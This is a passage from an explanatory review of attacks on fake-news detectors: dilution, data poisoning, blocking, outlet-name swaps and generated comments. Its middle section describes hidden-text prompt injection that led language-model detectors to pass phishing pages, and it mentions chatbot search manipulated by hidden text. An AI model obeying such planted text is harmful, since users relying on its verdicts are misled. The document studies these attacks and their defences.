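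The researchers then tested whether language models mistake such copies for independent confirmation. The models judged claims about invented people, so they could not rely on prior knowledge. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted 21 percent of the lies after one report and 90 percent after three identical reports from different outlets. A note explaining that all three were reprints of one story made no significant difference. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every lie when given the same note, but it also rejected the true claims.

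Since a warning didn't help Phi-4, Metales and colleagues removed the copies before the model saw them. Their program links reports that share most of their wording into a chain and shows the model only the earliest report from each chain. To catch reworded copies, it also links a report to an earlier one if fewer than 40 percent of its names, numbers and quotations are new. They tested this by inserting true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. The table shows the share of false claims that Phi-4 accepted.

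| How the lie spreads | All reports shown | One report per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Real reprints | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Copies reworded by a language model | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Reworded copies with invented details | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Two outlets in collusion | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The fall from 0.57 to 0.09 is partly circular, because the reprints in this test came from chains that the same wording comparison had found earlier, so the program was almost certain to find them again. It caught 92 percent of the reprints that the researchers had edited themselves. At that rate, the chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 percent, and a single missed copy looks like a second source. In a simulation based on the 92 percent rate, Phi-4 still accepted 33 percent of the copied lies. The simulation treats each miss as independent, which may be too pessimistic, so the true figure for lightly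 edited copies is probably between 9 and 33 percent.

The results for reworded copies don't have this problem, because a language model wrote the copies without reference to the program. These results are stronger evidence that the defence works, although an attacker can undo much of its effect by adding a few made-up names and quotations. The program also recognised only 17 percent of cases of ordinary borrowing, in which journalists had reworked material from a shared source.

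Removing copies made Phi-4 accept 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. Llama 3.2, a smaller model that depends more on repetition, accepted 10 points fewer. Phi-4 was not a good fact-checker even before the copies were removed, since it accepted only about half of the true claims. In each test, the models were given only the outlet's name and the sentence containing the claim, and a detector that reads whole articles might weigh copies differently.

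The method cannot detect collusion. If two outlets agree on a lie and each writes its own story, neither has copied the other, so the program correctly treats them as separate chains. Exposing the collusion would take information from outside the articles, such as who owns the outlets.

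## Simulated publishers that hide or dilute false content

Most of the attacks described so far alter single articles and have been tested on a fixed detector. A publisher of false news has more options, because it controls everything its outlet publishes over time. The platform can respond by retraining its detector on recent articles. Horne and colleagues simulated both the publisher's tactics and the platform's retraining in 2019.

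### The outlets and the detector

The dataset contained about 158,500 articles on US politics from 48 outlets, covering 40 weeks of 2018. Sixteen outlets were mainstream, such as Reuters and NPR, 16 were unreliable, such as Infowars and Natural News, and 16 were biased, such as Daily Kos and RedState. These groups were based on ratings by NewsGuard and Open Sources. Each article was given its outlet's label. One detector separated mainstream from unreliable articles, and another separated mainstream from biased ones.

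Neither was a deep-learning model. Horne and colleagues described each article with 197 hand-made features, of which 99 measure the body, 97 measure the headline, and one records whether the outlet has a Wikipedia page. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, used these features to label the article. The researchers left deep learning to future work, so their results may not hold for detectors built on BERT or its successors.

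After training on two weeks of articles from February, the detector for unreliable news had a ROC AUC of 0.94. Without any attack or retraining, its ROC AUC fell to 0.87 over the next 38 weeks as the news changed. Retraining raised scores in the later weeks by up to 0.08. In the attack experiments, the retrained version was trained from scratch every week on the latest eight weeks of articles, which takes little effort because articles are labelled by outlet.

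The simulated attacks began on 1 April. Horne and colleagues showed the scores during the attacks only in graphs, so the table describes the changes in words.

| What the unreliable or biased outlets do | Detector never retrained | Detector retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion: mix mainstream sentences into their articles | Performance falls, more so with more text and more outlets | Clear fall, then full recovery within weeks |
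| Poisoning: behave like mainstream outlets for one to eight weeks | Not tested | Large fall while it lasts, then almost immediate recovery |
| Blocking: stop the detector from collecting their articles | Not tested | No change for eight weeks, then a steep fall |

### Diluting an article with real news

For the evasion attack, the researchers copied random sentences from a random mainstream article into an unreliable one from the same week, leaving the false content unchanged. The added text ranged from 10 to 150 percent of the unreliable article's original length, so a 10-sentence article gained between 1 and 15 sentences.

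Dilution works because many of the detector's features are roughly averages. Suppose the article's 10 sentences contain four exclamation marks, or 0.4 per sentence, and the detector has learned to flag anything above 0.2. Adding one sentence without exclamation marks lowers the figure to 0.36, which is still too high. Adding fifteen lowers it to 0.16, and the article passes. But if mainstream articles hardly ever use exclamation marks, a detector retrained on diluted articles can lower its limit to 0.1 and catch the article again. Horne and colleagues explain the recovery similarly. They think emotional wording and other marks of unreliable news matter more than the marks of good journalism, and adding sober sentences doesn't remove them.

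The recovery likely has other causes that have less to do with the writing. Adding sentences to the body doesn't change the headline or the Wikipedia feature, so 98 of the 197 features kept their old values. The attackers also never adapted, and mixed in random sentences at a fixed rate for months while the detector got new, correctly labelled examples every week.

Those labels depend on the platform already knowing that the outlet is unreliable, and a new site has no rating. When Horne and colleagues tested their detector, without any attack, on outlets it had never seen, its ROC AUC averaged 0.86 but ranged from about 0.40 to 1.0 depending on the choice of outlets, partly because some test sets were lopsided. They didn't test dilution by an unknown outlet, which is probably what a determined publisher would do.

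### Weeks of good behaviour

Poisoning means corrupting the examples a detector learns from. In this version, a disreputable outlet publishes decent journalism for a while, so the detector learns to associate decent journalism with the label "unreliable". The aim is to demote mainstream articles by making them look suspicious to the detector.

The simulated attack largely failed. Whether one or five outlets took part, most of the resulting errors were the attackers' own articles being labelled "mainstream". Only a few real mainstream articles were wrongly labelled "unreliable", mainly towards the end of an eight-week attack. Horne and colleagues conclude that the attackers harm themselves more than their victims.

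Even the large fall in performance is partly an artefact of labelling articles by outlet. To simulate good behaviour, the researchers replaced the attackers' features with those of real mainstream articles. A detector that labels such an article "mainstream" classifies the text correctly, but this counts as an error because the article carries its outlet's label. Most of these errors disappear as soon as the outlets return to their usual content, which also explains why performance recovers so quickly.

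The researchers did not simulate a more dangerous attack, in which an unreliable outlet copies true stories, as real ones do with agency news. Copying puts the same text in the training data twice with opposite labels. Whenever they gave a mainstream article's features to an attacker, they removed that article from the mainstream set, because they wanted to simulate better behaviour rather than copying.

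Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues (2023) tried something similar in *Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection*. Their attacker wants a detector to reject a particular true article but can't edit it, so they add mislabelled copies of it to the training data. With 1,000 copies, both detectors tested misclassified the article. Adding other mislabelled examples that the detector had been sure about fooled the simpler detector but not the more flexible one.

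However, the experiment uses single numbers between 0 and 1 in place of news articles. Each number's label depends on whether it is above 0.5, and the detectors are logistic regressions with two or three parameters. The experiment illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how many copies an attacker would need in practice. A platform could also weaken the attack by removing duplicates before training.

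### Cutting off the training data

Blocking did the most lasting damage. The outlets stopped the detector from collecting their articles, but users kept sharing them, so the detector still had to classify them. Performance did not fall for eight weeks because the training data still held older examples, but it fell sharply once those expired.

More outlets caused more damage, but even one did serious harm. In each test, that outlet was the most prolific in its group (True Pundit among the unreliable outlets, News Busters among the biased ones). With only 16 outlets in a group, losing the largest removes a large part of the examples. A platform that collects articles from hundreds of unreliable outlets would presumably be affected much less by losing one.

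Keeping old training examples is also an easy remedy for blocking. Without an attack, a detector trained on everything since February did about as well as one trained on the last eight weeks, so keeping the old examples adds some computing time but has little other downside. Horne and colleagues suggest keeping examples for longer, replacing the lost outlets with similar ones, or pausing retraining when data runs short. They didn't test any of these against blocking. Still, weekly retraining defeats dilution but makes a detector vulnerable to blocking, which wouldn't harm one that never retrains.

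On today's web, reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the automated visitors it doesn't want. Among sites with this file, 60.0 percent of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI company's crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so was 23 percent in September 2023.

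Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, so some sites also refuse the connection outright. The gap is smaller here, with 16.9 percent of the reputable sites and 9.8 percent of the misinformation sites refusing two crawlers associated with the AI company Anthropic. None of this shows how either kind of site would treat a crawler that gathers articles for a fake news detector. But a developer who relies on AI crawlers and obeys robots.txt would mostly lose examples of good journalism, the reverse of what Horne and colleagues simulated. If they are right that the marks of unreliable news matter most, this loss should harm the detector less than the one they simulated.

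### A misreported result

Later papers sometimes describe this study wrongly. Le and colleagues, in the introduction to their paper on malicious comments, cite it as evidence that an attacker can fool a detector by replacing the source of a fake story with that of a real one. Horne and colleagues mixed in text and, in the poisoning attack, replaced the list of feature values that represents an article. They did not swap bylines, outlet names or web addresses.

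A page later, Le and colleagues correctly write that the attack replaces "features". The closest thing to a change of source is the Wikipedia feature, which presumably changed along with the other 196 features. Even so, the poisoning attack can't show that a fake story passes as real under a respectable name, because the replacement values describe genuine mainstream articles rather than a false story.

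### Dilution and detectors that follow the text

A random forest that uses counts and averages cannot detect whether one sentence follows from the last. A neural detector that processes the text in order might, so stray sentences from another article could reveal the manipulation.

In a student project, *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover*, Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) tested blended articles on Grover, a 2019 neural model that both writes news articles and detects machine-written ones. They began with eight articles by people and eight by Grover. As they replaced more sentences in a human-written article with sentences from other human-written articles, Grover eventually labelled every blend "machine-written", although people had written every sentence. Ji and colleagues attributed this to the broken flow.

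The test most similar to dilution added sentences to machine-written articles without replacing any. Grover's confidence that the text was machine-written fell at first, and it classified one article as human-written. After more insertions, its confidence was high again. More dilution therefore worked against the attacker, although it had helped against the random forest.

Eight articles are far too few to establish a rule, as Ji and colleagues admit, and one of them fooled Grover at every stage, even when the whole text was machine-written. More importantly, the experiment doesn't measure fake news detection, because Grover detects machine-written text, and both people and machines can write true or false stories. The experiment still gives reason to doubt that dilution works on every kind of detector.

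Grover may also miss small amounts of machine-written text. When the students replaced sentences in human-written articles with sentences from another language model, GPT-2, Grover didn't consistently flag the articles until an average of 23 percent of the sentences had changed. The figure for individual articles ranged from 4.5 to 36 percent.

Schuster and colleagues tested more directly whether a detector can tell true text from false. They used Grover to extend news articles with short passages, some true and some false. A style-based neural detector classified the passages correctly 71 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for always guessing the more common label. Its accuracy was 62 percent for false passages of up to ten words. Because Grover wrote both the true and the false passages, the detector could not use machine-like wording to tell them apart, and a short false passage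 in an otherwise accurate article gave it little other evidence.

Recent language models detect such mixtures less reliably than outright fabrications. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) used language models to produce 6,798 fake articles based on claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Some articles develop a false claim, some change small details of a claim, and some put a true claim in a misleading context. Gemini 3 Flash, set to a medium amount of reasoning, labelled about 95 percent of the articles that develop a false claim as fake, but only 66 percent of each of the other two types. GPT-5.1 labelled 88 percent of the articles that develop a false claim as fake, compared with 52 percent of those with changed details and 47 percent of those with misleading contexts. Both models have since had successors.

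The collection contains no real articles, so a detector that called everything fake would score 100 percent, and the scores don't measure false alarms. The gap in scores between the kinds of story is more reliable than the scores themselves, because each model's general tendency to label articles fake affects its scores on every kind.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model revise every story in one of four ways. Stories with added true statements were harder to detect than stories with added quotations invented for authorities, probably because an invented quotation is one more thing the detector can flag. Adding true statements this way is the closest modern equivalent of diluting fake news with facts, and unlike randomly copied sentences, the additions fit the story. However, the study compared the four kinds of revision only with each other, so it doesn't show how many more stories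 got through than if the model had added nothing.

### Text that readers cannot see

Horne and colleagues also proposed a way to dilute an article without boring its readers. The publisher would put real news at the bottom of the page in the colour of the background, so that readers wouldn't see it but a scraper (a program that copies text from web pages) would still collect it. They didn't build such a page or test it on a scraper. They simulated the hidden version with the 150 percent mixture, assuming that the scraper collects all of the hidden text and the detector treats it like the rest.

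If the detector is a language model, hidden text can also give it instructions, because it receives its own instructions and the untrusted article as one stream of text, according to the survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026). Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) traces its prominence to March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan used hidden text on a web page to make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information. The Guardian later found that hidden text could make ChatGPT's search praise a product whose visible reviews were bad, according to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*.

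Hidden instructions don't always work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one that authors had reportedly hidden in a scientific paper to get a favourable review. The language model ignored the request to leave out weaknesses, and it would have given a positive review anyway. In Search Engine World's undated test, *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, one assistant obeyed the hidden text and three warned the user about it. That test is weak evidence because a trade website ran it, apparently on only one page.

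The most thorough test of hidden text on a detector concerns phishing, the use of fake login pages to steal passwords. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built login pages imitating ten well-known brands and placed 25 messages in eight places on each, producing 2,000 pages. Some messages were invisible and others were easy to overlook. Four language models received each page's code, screenshot and web address. Without the messages, the models classified every page as phishing. The table shows how often the messages prevented this.

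| Model | Short instructions | Detailed instructions | With the proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

These figures include cases in which the model refused to answer or answered in an unusable format. A platform could send those to a human reviewer, so fewer pages would actually have passed as harmless. The most effective messages claimed that the page had an innocent purpose, such as security training, instead of giving orders.

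The defence marks everything on the page as untrusted, looks up the brand's genuine web addresses and checks the format of the answer. It nearly eliminated the problem for GPT-5 on these pages. Of 225 altered versions of real phishing pages, 8.9 percent still got through, compared with 52.0 percent with short instructions. However, the defence raised the false alarm rate of Gemma, the weakest model, from 6.5 to 25.2 percent on 250 ordinary websites.

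There seems to be no comparable test on news. A detector can recognize a phishing page by its web address, which an attacker can't easily disguise, but a false news story may contain no such evidence. Hidden text could therefore be more effective against a news detector. But the most effective message in the phishing test, a claim to be a training exercise, would make little sense in a news story.

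Invisible text generally worked better than text that was visible but inconspicuous. Giving the detector only what a reader would see would block text that the browser never displays. However, faint or tiny letters remain in a screenshot, and the better a model is at reading images, the more likely it is to pick them up. *PhantomLint* (2025) searches documents for instructions hidden from people by any method. The hidden paragraphs that Horne and colleagues imagined contain only real news, so this search would probably miss them. Comparing the displayed text with the underlying text would reveal them.

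### The price in lost readers

Each of these attacks has a disadvantage for the publisher, which Horne and colleagues regard as a defence in itself. At 150 percent, 15 of every 25 sentences a reader sees come from other publishers' news. Poisoning requires an outlet to stop publishing falsehoods for weeks, even though its readers came for them. To do real harm, it might have to stop for much longer than the detector's eight-week memory. Imitating mainstream style throughout would also mean giving up the simple, angry language that tends to spread well.

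These arguments come from earlier research on what people share. The study didn't measure readership, so nobody knows how many readers an outlet would lose. Horne and colleagues also expected that a publisher would have to hire editors or develop special software to write like a mainstream outlet, but language models have made such writing cheap since 2019.

Blocking and hidden text don't drive away readers, because the visible page stays the same. This makes them more attractive than the other methods, but anyone who inspects the page can find hidden text, and it is hard to explain innocently.

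Visible dilution may also weaken a publisher's message less than it appears to. An outlet that puts its main claim in the headline could fill the body with borrowed news and still reach people who read only the headline. But the headline would have to stay as blunt as before, so the detector could still use all 97 of its headline features.

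## Swapping the outlet's name

Dilution and hidden text take some work, and the story still carries a disreputable outlet's name afterwards. Someone reposting a story can instead put a trusted outlet's name above it without changing the text. This can only fool a detector that takes the source into account.

### The same article under eight mastheads

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) is the most thorough test of this in vision-language models, language models that accept images as well as text. Liao and Cao turned six neutral articles, on subjects such as a reservoir and coral, into screenshots of web pages and changed the masthead, the outlet's name at the top. They then asked the model, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and measured how far it leaned towards "Yes".

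The measure is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No", L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "Yes". Zero means the two answers are equally likely. The Daily Mirror, for example, scored +1.06, which gives p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.06) ≈ 0.74, so "Yes" was about 2.9 times as likely as "No". The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model.

| Masthead | Log-odds | Probability of "Yes" |
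|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | +6.32 | 0.998 |
| Reuters | +5.80 | 0.997 |
| The Guardian | +4.42 | 0.99 |
| BBC | +3.91 | 0.98 |
| Daily Mail | +1.48 | 0.81 |
| Daily Mirror | +1.06 | 0.74 |
| The Sun | −0.66 | 0.34 |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | 0.01 |

The order is close to the one in Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would be an identical order). The Daily Mail is the main exception, since Media Bias/Fact Check rates its credibility as low.

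The size of the effect means less than its direction. With four other wordings of the question, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring outlets was 3.3 to 4.6 points instead of 10.9, and two of those wordings produced a noticeably different order. Layout also contributed a little. The four respected outlets appeared in a broadsheet design and the other four in a tabloid design, and with no masthead the broadsheet design scored about 1 point higher. But the Daily Mail and the National Enquirer shared a design and were still 6 points apart.

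A bigger problem is that the question is about the source, and The New York Times is a more credible source than the National Enquirer, whichever article appears under its name. A large effect from changing the outlet's name is therefore partly correct, and a model that gave all eight outlets the same score would have done worse.

### Brand against content

One of Liao and Cao's tests does concern how a model judges the article. They wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. The well-sourced version names its sources and cites public records, while the "red-flag" version relies on anonymous sources and sensational wording. The table shows the average log-odds.

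| Masthead | Well-sourced | Red-flag |
|---|---|---|
| Respected outlets | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Tabloids | −1.00 | −4.21 |

Changing the outlet's name shifted the score by 5.83 on average, and changing the writing shifted it by 3.25, so the source counted for about 1.8 times as much as the content (95 percent confidence interval 1.41 to 2.36). A red-flag story under a respected name still scored the equivalent of a 0.83 probability of "Yes", compared with 0.27 for a well-sourced story under a tabloid's name. The 0.27 seems to be due largely to the National Enquirer, which Liao and Cao single out because its score stayed negative even when the story was well sourced.

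The model did detect the difference in the writing. When Liao and Cao asked it whether the article cited specific named sources, records or figures, its answers changed with the text and hardly depended on the outlet's name.

This result is decent evidence that a reputable outlet's name can make up for poor sourcing. It doesn't test fake news detection, because both versions state the same facts and the question was still about the source. It suggests that a trusted name could help with promotion, but it doesn't show how many false stories would get through. Reposting a true story under a tabloid's name could also serve demotion, though only the copy would get the bad label.

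### Logos and addresses, but not bylines

A logo can affect the scores without the outlet's name. When Liao and Cao showed only the logo, the scores still covered a range of 7.08. The BBC's logo scored higher than its name (+5.92 against +3.91), and the National Enquirer's logo hurt its score much less than its name did.

They also compared the influence of source and content on seven vision-language models, using five cues. A ratio above 1 means that the cue outweighed the quality of the writing.

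| Cue | The two versions | Ratio, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Models with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masthead | Respected outlet or tabloid | 1.79 | 5 of 7 |
| Web address | nytimes.com or infowars.com | 1.49 | 4 of 7 |
| Layout | Broadsheet or social media post | 0.28 | 1 of 7 |
| Authority in the text | Named expert or anonymous insider | 0.10 | 0 of 7 |
| Author | Bob Woodward or "a contributor" | 0.06 | 0 of 7 |

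Liao and Cao conclude that the models respond to the outlet's identity, in whatever form it appears, rather than to any sign of authority. That may be right, but the question's wording could have produced the same pattern, because a reporter or a quoted expert isn't a "news source" in the usual sense. The contrasts are also unequal, because InfoWars is notorious while "a contributor" is merely unknown, and no byline named a notorious author. Layout wasn't harmless in every model either. Besides the model with a ratio above 1, two others had ratios of 0.78 and 0.94.

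### Turning the effect down

Liao and Cao also changed the internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits this activity into components, to find one that was active for distrusted outlets. They then added this component while the model processed pages from respected outlets, a technique called steering. For red-flag stories, the gap between respected outlets and tabloids fell by 41 percent, from 5.79 to 3.44. The model kept 75 percent of its sensitivity to the writing.

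Steering shows that this component affects the answer, but it would be a crude defence. It lowers the scores of genuine and forged pages alike, and someone has to decide which pages to apply it to.

Telling the detector to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet worked better, cutting the gap by 89 percent. But it also lowered the score for red-flag stories under respected outlets' names to −6.67, a probability of about 0.001, even though these contained the same facts as the well-sourced versions. The instruction may therefore have replaced one weakness with another, since a sober rewrite can fool a detector that ignores the outlet and judges by writing style.

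### Source preference in text

Language models that read only text also favour some outlets. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. Several models, mainly the larger ones, consistently picked the same outlets.

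They then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same news. Each model chose one of three articles per event. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, the choices shifted with the names, and articles from right-leaning outlets were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist one. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

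That seems to contradict Liao and Cao's success with a plain instruction, but one task involves choosing among three articles and the other involves judging one. The instructions also differ, since "weigh only the evidence" gives a model something else to go by, unlike "do not be biased". Neither study tried the other's instruction, so it would be unwise to count on either.

The preference persists in newer models. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, several of them from 2026, on choosing products, hotels and research papers. The models chose the same item more often when it was labelled with a source they preferred. Hiding the source weakened the preference. The tasks didn't include news.

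An attacker may not need a real outlet's name. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?* (a different Schuster from the negation study), gave 13 open models two conflicting tables of facts about an invented person, organisation or other subject. They attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. If an answer's probability rises from 50 percent without named sources to 60 percent when a newspaper supports it and a social media user supports the alternative, the preference for the newspaper is 10 percentage points.

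Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second. In 11 of the 13 models, both ranked above private individuals and social media users. The newspapers had made-up titles, such as a fictional town's name followed by "Herald", so a name that sounded like a newspaper's was enough to get the higher ranking. This helps pink slime sites, which pose as local papers.

However, when a social media user's table appeared twice under the same user name, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider credibility removed nearly four fifths of this effect, while largely preserving the original ranking of sources.

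### Swaps in true-or-false tasks

A few studies come closer to the task of deciding whether an article is false, which differs from choosing the better article. Their results conflict on whether a prestigious source helps a falsehood pass as true.

In their experiment with lies about invented people, Metales and colleagues also varied the outlets' names, attributing the three reports of each lie either to invented outlets or to Reuters, AP and BBC News. The table gives the share of lies accepted when the three reports were word-for-word identical.

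| Model | Invented outlets | Reuters, AP and BBC News |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 71% | 69% |
| Phi-4 | 90% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 50% |

Adding famous outlets' names didn't make the models more likely to accept the false reports, and it made two models less likely to, possibly because three rival news organisations seldom publish identical text. When the reports differed in wording, the names changed acceptance by at most 3 points. In most cases acceptance was already close to 100 percent and could hardly have risen, but Llama's started at 34 percent and didn't change either. The experiment didn't include any outlet with a bad reputation, so it can't show how much acceptance would rise if such an outlet's name were replaced.

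An older study, *In Generative AI we Trust* (Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2023), also found little effect. In it, ChatGPT and Bing Chat classified 25 statements as true, false or borderline, in three languages. Each statement appeared either without a source or attributed to US officials, Russian officials, US social media users or Russian social media users. Across 750 answers, the source had no statistically significant effect on how often the chatbots gave a wrong verdict. But none of the sources was a news outlet, and with only 25 statements the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

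Two papers from 2026 point the other way. In *Confident but Conflicted*, four models moved slightly towards clearly false claims as the stated source became more prestigious, the most prestigious being the World Health Organization. But when the claims were phrased in absolute terms, a prestigious source moved the models further away from them. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tested systems that search for material and write reports from it. The systems adopted false conclusions from high-authority sources 61.0 percent of the time and from low-authority sources 46.2 percent of the time. The form of the source made a bigger difference. The systems adopted false conclusions 61.0 percent of the time when the text was presented as a research paper, 44.0 percent when it was a news article and 37.5 percent when it was a social media post.

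None of these experiments measured how often replacing only the outlet's name on a false news article changes its label from "fake" to "real", so the swap has no attack success rate to compare with those for rewriting or word replacement. Such a test would take few resources. A good version would include respected, unknown and notorious outlets, with questions about the article's claims instead of its source.

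### A good record and a borrowed name

Paying attention to the source isn't a mistake in itself. An outlet's record is evidence about its next story, particularly when nobody else has reported it yet. Bayes' rule describes how to combine that evidence with the text. If the text is equally telling whichever outlet publishes it, the log-odds simply add up:

log-odds that the story is true = log-odds from the outlet's record + ln(P(text | true) ÷ P(text | false))

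Liao and Cao's model behaved much like this. Better sourcing raised the score by 3.29 for respected outlets and 3.21 for tabloids. So a ratio of 1.8 doesn't prove that the model gives the source too much weight, because the right weight depends on how often each outlet is wrong, which the experiment didn't measure.

Some evidence suggests that reputation also helps in practice. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) had five models rank websites by authority. The best ranking used only the domain names and had a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank, a measure of how many important pages link to a site. Adding text from the page usually made the rankings worse. When models answered 120 yes-or-no questions from web documents, filtering the documents by authority made the answers more accurate. However, PageRank measures prominence rather than honesty, and the questions favoured the filter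 because they covered topics on which obscure sites are often wrong.

However, models' knowledge of outlets' reputations is patchy. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, had nine models rate 7,523 news sites from the web address alone. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with those of human experts. The latter is far below the 0.88 for Liao and Cao's eight outlets, probably because those outlets came from the two ends of the scale. Fame doesn't seem to explain the gap, as Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and the accuracy of its rating. All nine models also rated left-leaning outlets too favourably relative to right-leaning ones. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found another kind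 of prejudice, with four models agreeing less with the same statements when the stated author was Chinese.

The larger difficulty is that anyone can copy an outlet's name, but the outlet's record for accuracy covers only its own stories. Suppose 99 percent of an outlet's stories are true, but one in ten items that reach a detector under its name is a false story forged by an attacker. Only about 89 percent of those items are then true, and more than nine tenths of the false ones are forgeries. The name is still good evidence on average, but it is misleading for the items an attacker chooses to forge.

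Models can also confuse one source with another without anyone trying to trick them. Five of the nine models Yang and Menczer tested mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site (aldf.com) for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's (aldf.org). In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its full name but 53 percent under its real X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit such errors, though they didn't test fake identities.

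A platform can prevent part of this by taking the source from the link a user shares and matching the exact address against a list of known outlets. A cloned news site with a lookalike address would then count as unknown instead of inheriting the original's reputation. This check doesn't work on a screenshot, because its masthead, logo and address bar are only parts of a picture. It is safe to ignore them when judging credibility, but then a genuine screenshot from a good newspaper doesn't benefit from the newspaper's reputation.

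## Attacks by people who cannot edit the article

An attacker can put another outlet's masthead only on a copy of a story. Normally, only the publisher can edit the original. Le and colleagues started from this limit in their 2020 study of malicious comments. They pointed out that earlier attacks on fake news detectors mostly assumed the attacker owned the story, but someone hired to promote or discredit a story may have had no part in writing it.

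Outsiders can still comment on the article, share it from accounts they control, or post a copy or a link with another headline. Which of these works depends on what information the detector uses. Planted comments can't affect a detector that doesn't use comments, and coordinated sharing only affects one that tracks who spreads a story. Readers expect slang and typos in comments, so clumsy text stands out less there than in a news article.

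### How MALCOM writes a comment

Le and colleagues built MALCOM, a neural network that writes a short comment word by word. It takes the article as input, along with random numbers that make each attempt different. The team first trained it to imitate real comments, then added goals for fluency, relevance and effect on the detector's verdict.

For fluency, a second network learns to tell generated comments from real ones, and MALCOM learns to fool it. For relevance, a statistical measure penalises comments that stray from the topics of the headlines. (Headlines are short, and earlier research suggested that social media users often comment without reading further.) For the effect on the verdict, a detector reads the article with the new comment added, and MALCOM adjusts its wording to push the detector towards the label the attacker wants. Training minimises the sum of four penalties with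 equal weight:

L = L_imitation + L_fluency + L_relevance + L_verdict

If the attacker wants a fake article to pass as real, L_verdict is −ln(1 − p), where p is the detector's probability of "fake" after the comment is added. L_verdict is 2.3 if the comment leaves p at 0.9, and about 0.2 if it lowers p to 0.2. If the attacker wants a real article to be labelled fake, L_verdict is −ln p.

The program then writes several comments per article and keeps the one closest to the article's topic. Under a story about why Hollywood no longer casts Renée Zellweger, it wrote "why do we need to ruin this season", which sounds like a comment but has little to do with the story. Without the training for fluency and relevance, the program soon repeated the same few words.

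### Success rates and what they include

Le and colleagues used 4,792 celebrity stories from GossipCop and 5,476 items from PHEME, a collection of Twitter rumours about nine breaking news events. They trained MALCOM and the detectors on nine tenths of each dataset and ran the attacks on the remaining tenth. In the white-box test, they trained MALCOM against the detector it was attacking. In the black-box test, they used that detector as a stand-in for five others and tested the same comments on those five.

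The table shows how often each attack obtained the label "real". CopyCat, a simple comparison attack, takes a random existing comment from an article that has the desired label and covers a similar topic. HotFlip starts with such a comment and replaces its most influential word.

| Attack | GossipCop, white-box | GossipCop, five unseen detectors | PHEME, white-box | PHEME, five unseen detectors |
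|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Baseline" | 42% | 54% | 53% | 54% |
| CopyCat | 50% | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| HotFlip | 80% | 82% | 96% | 82% |
| MALCOM | 98% | 92% | 97% | 86% |

MALCOM got unseen detectors to label fake news as real about 90 percent of the time on average. It also got real news labelled fake about 92 percent of the time on GossipCop and 95 percent on PHEME, though only in white-box tests. One detector labelled a genuine Guardian story fake after MALCOM added the comment "he's a conservative from a few months ago".

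These rates look less impressive beside the "baseline" row, which the paper doesn't explain. A version of MALCOM trained only to imitate ordinary comments also succeeded 39 percent of the time on GossipCop and 52 percent on PHEME. The paper's definition of success seems to allow counting articles that would have been labelled real anyway. If so, the attack raises the rate from roughly half to over 90 percent, which is still a large effect. CopyCat's 50 percent on GossipCop would then be only 8 points better than no attack, but its 78 percent on PHEME would still be a substantial improvement.

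The detectors were also weak, with accuracy ranging from 65 to 76 percent on GossipCop and from 61 to 78 percent on PHEME. About 64 percent of the PHEME items are real, so labeling every item real would have been more accurate than the worst detector. PHEME also contains no article bodies, so a detector has little to use besides the comments.

In the black-box test, the attacker also benefited because all the detectors shared training data. Le and colleagues defend this setup by arguing that reliably labelled fake news is scarce and mostly public, so real attackers and platforms would probably share much of it. That is plausible for research detectors but less so for a platform with its own reviewers and private data. Le and colleagues recommend that platforms build private datasets, and they leave attacks across different datasets to future work.

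Finally, all these results are for articles with no comments yet. The planted comment is then the only one the detector sees.

### Filters and busy comment sections

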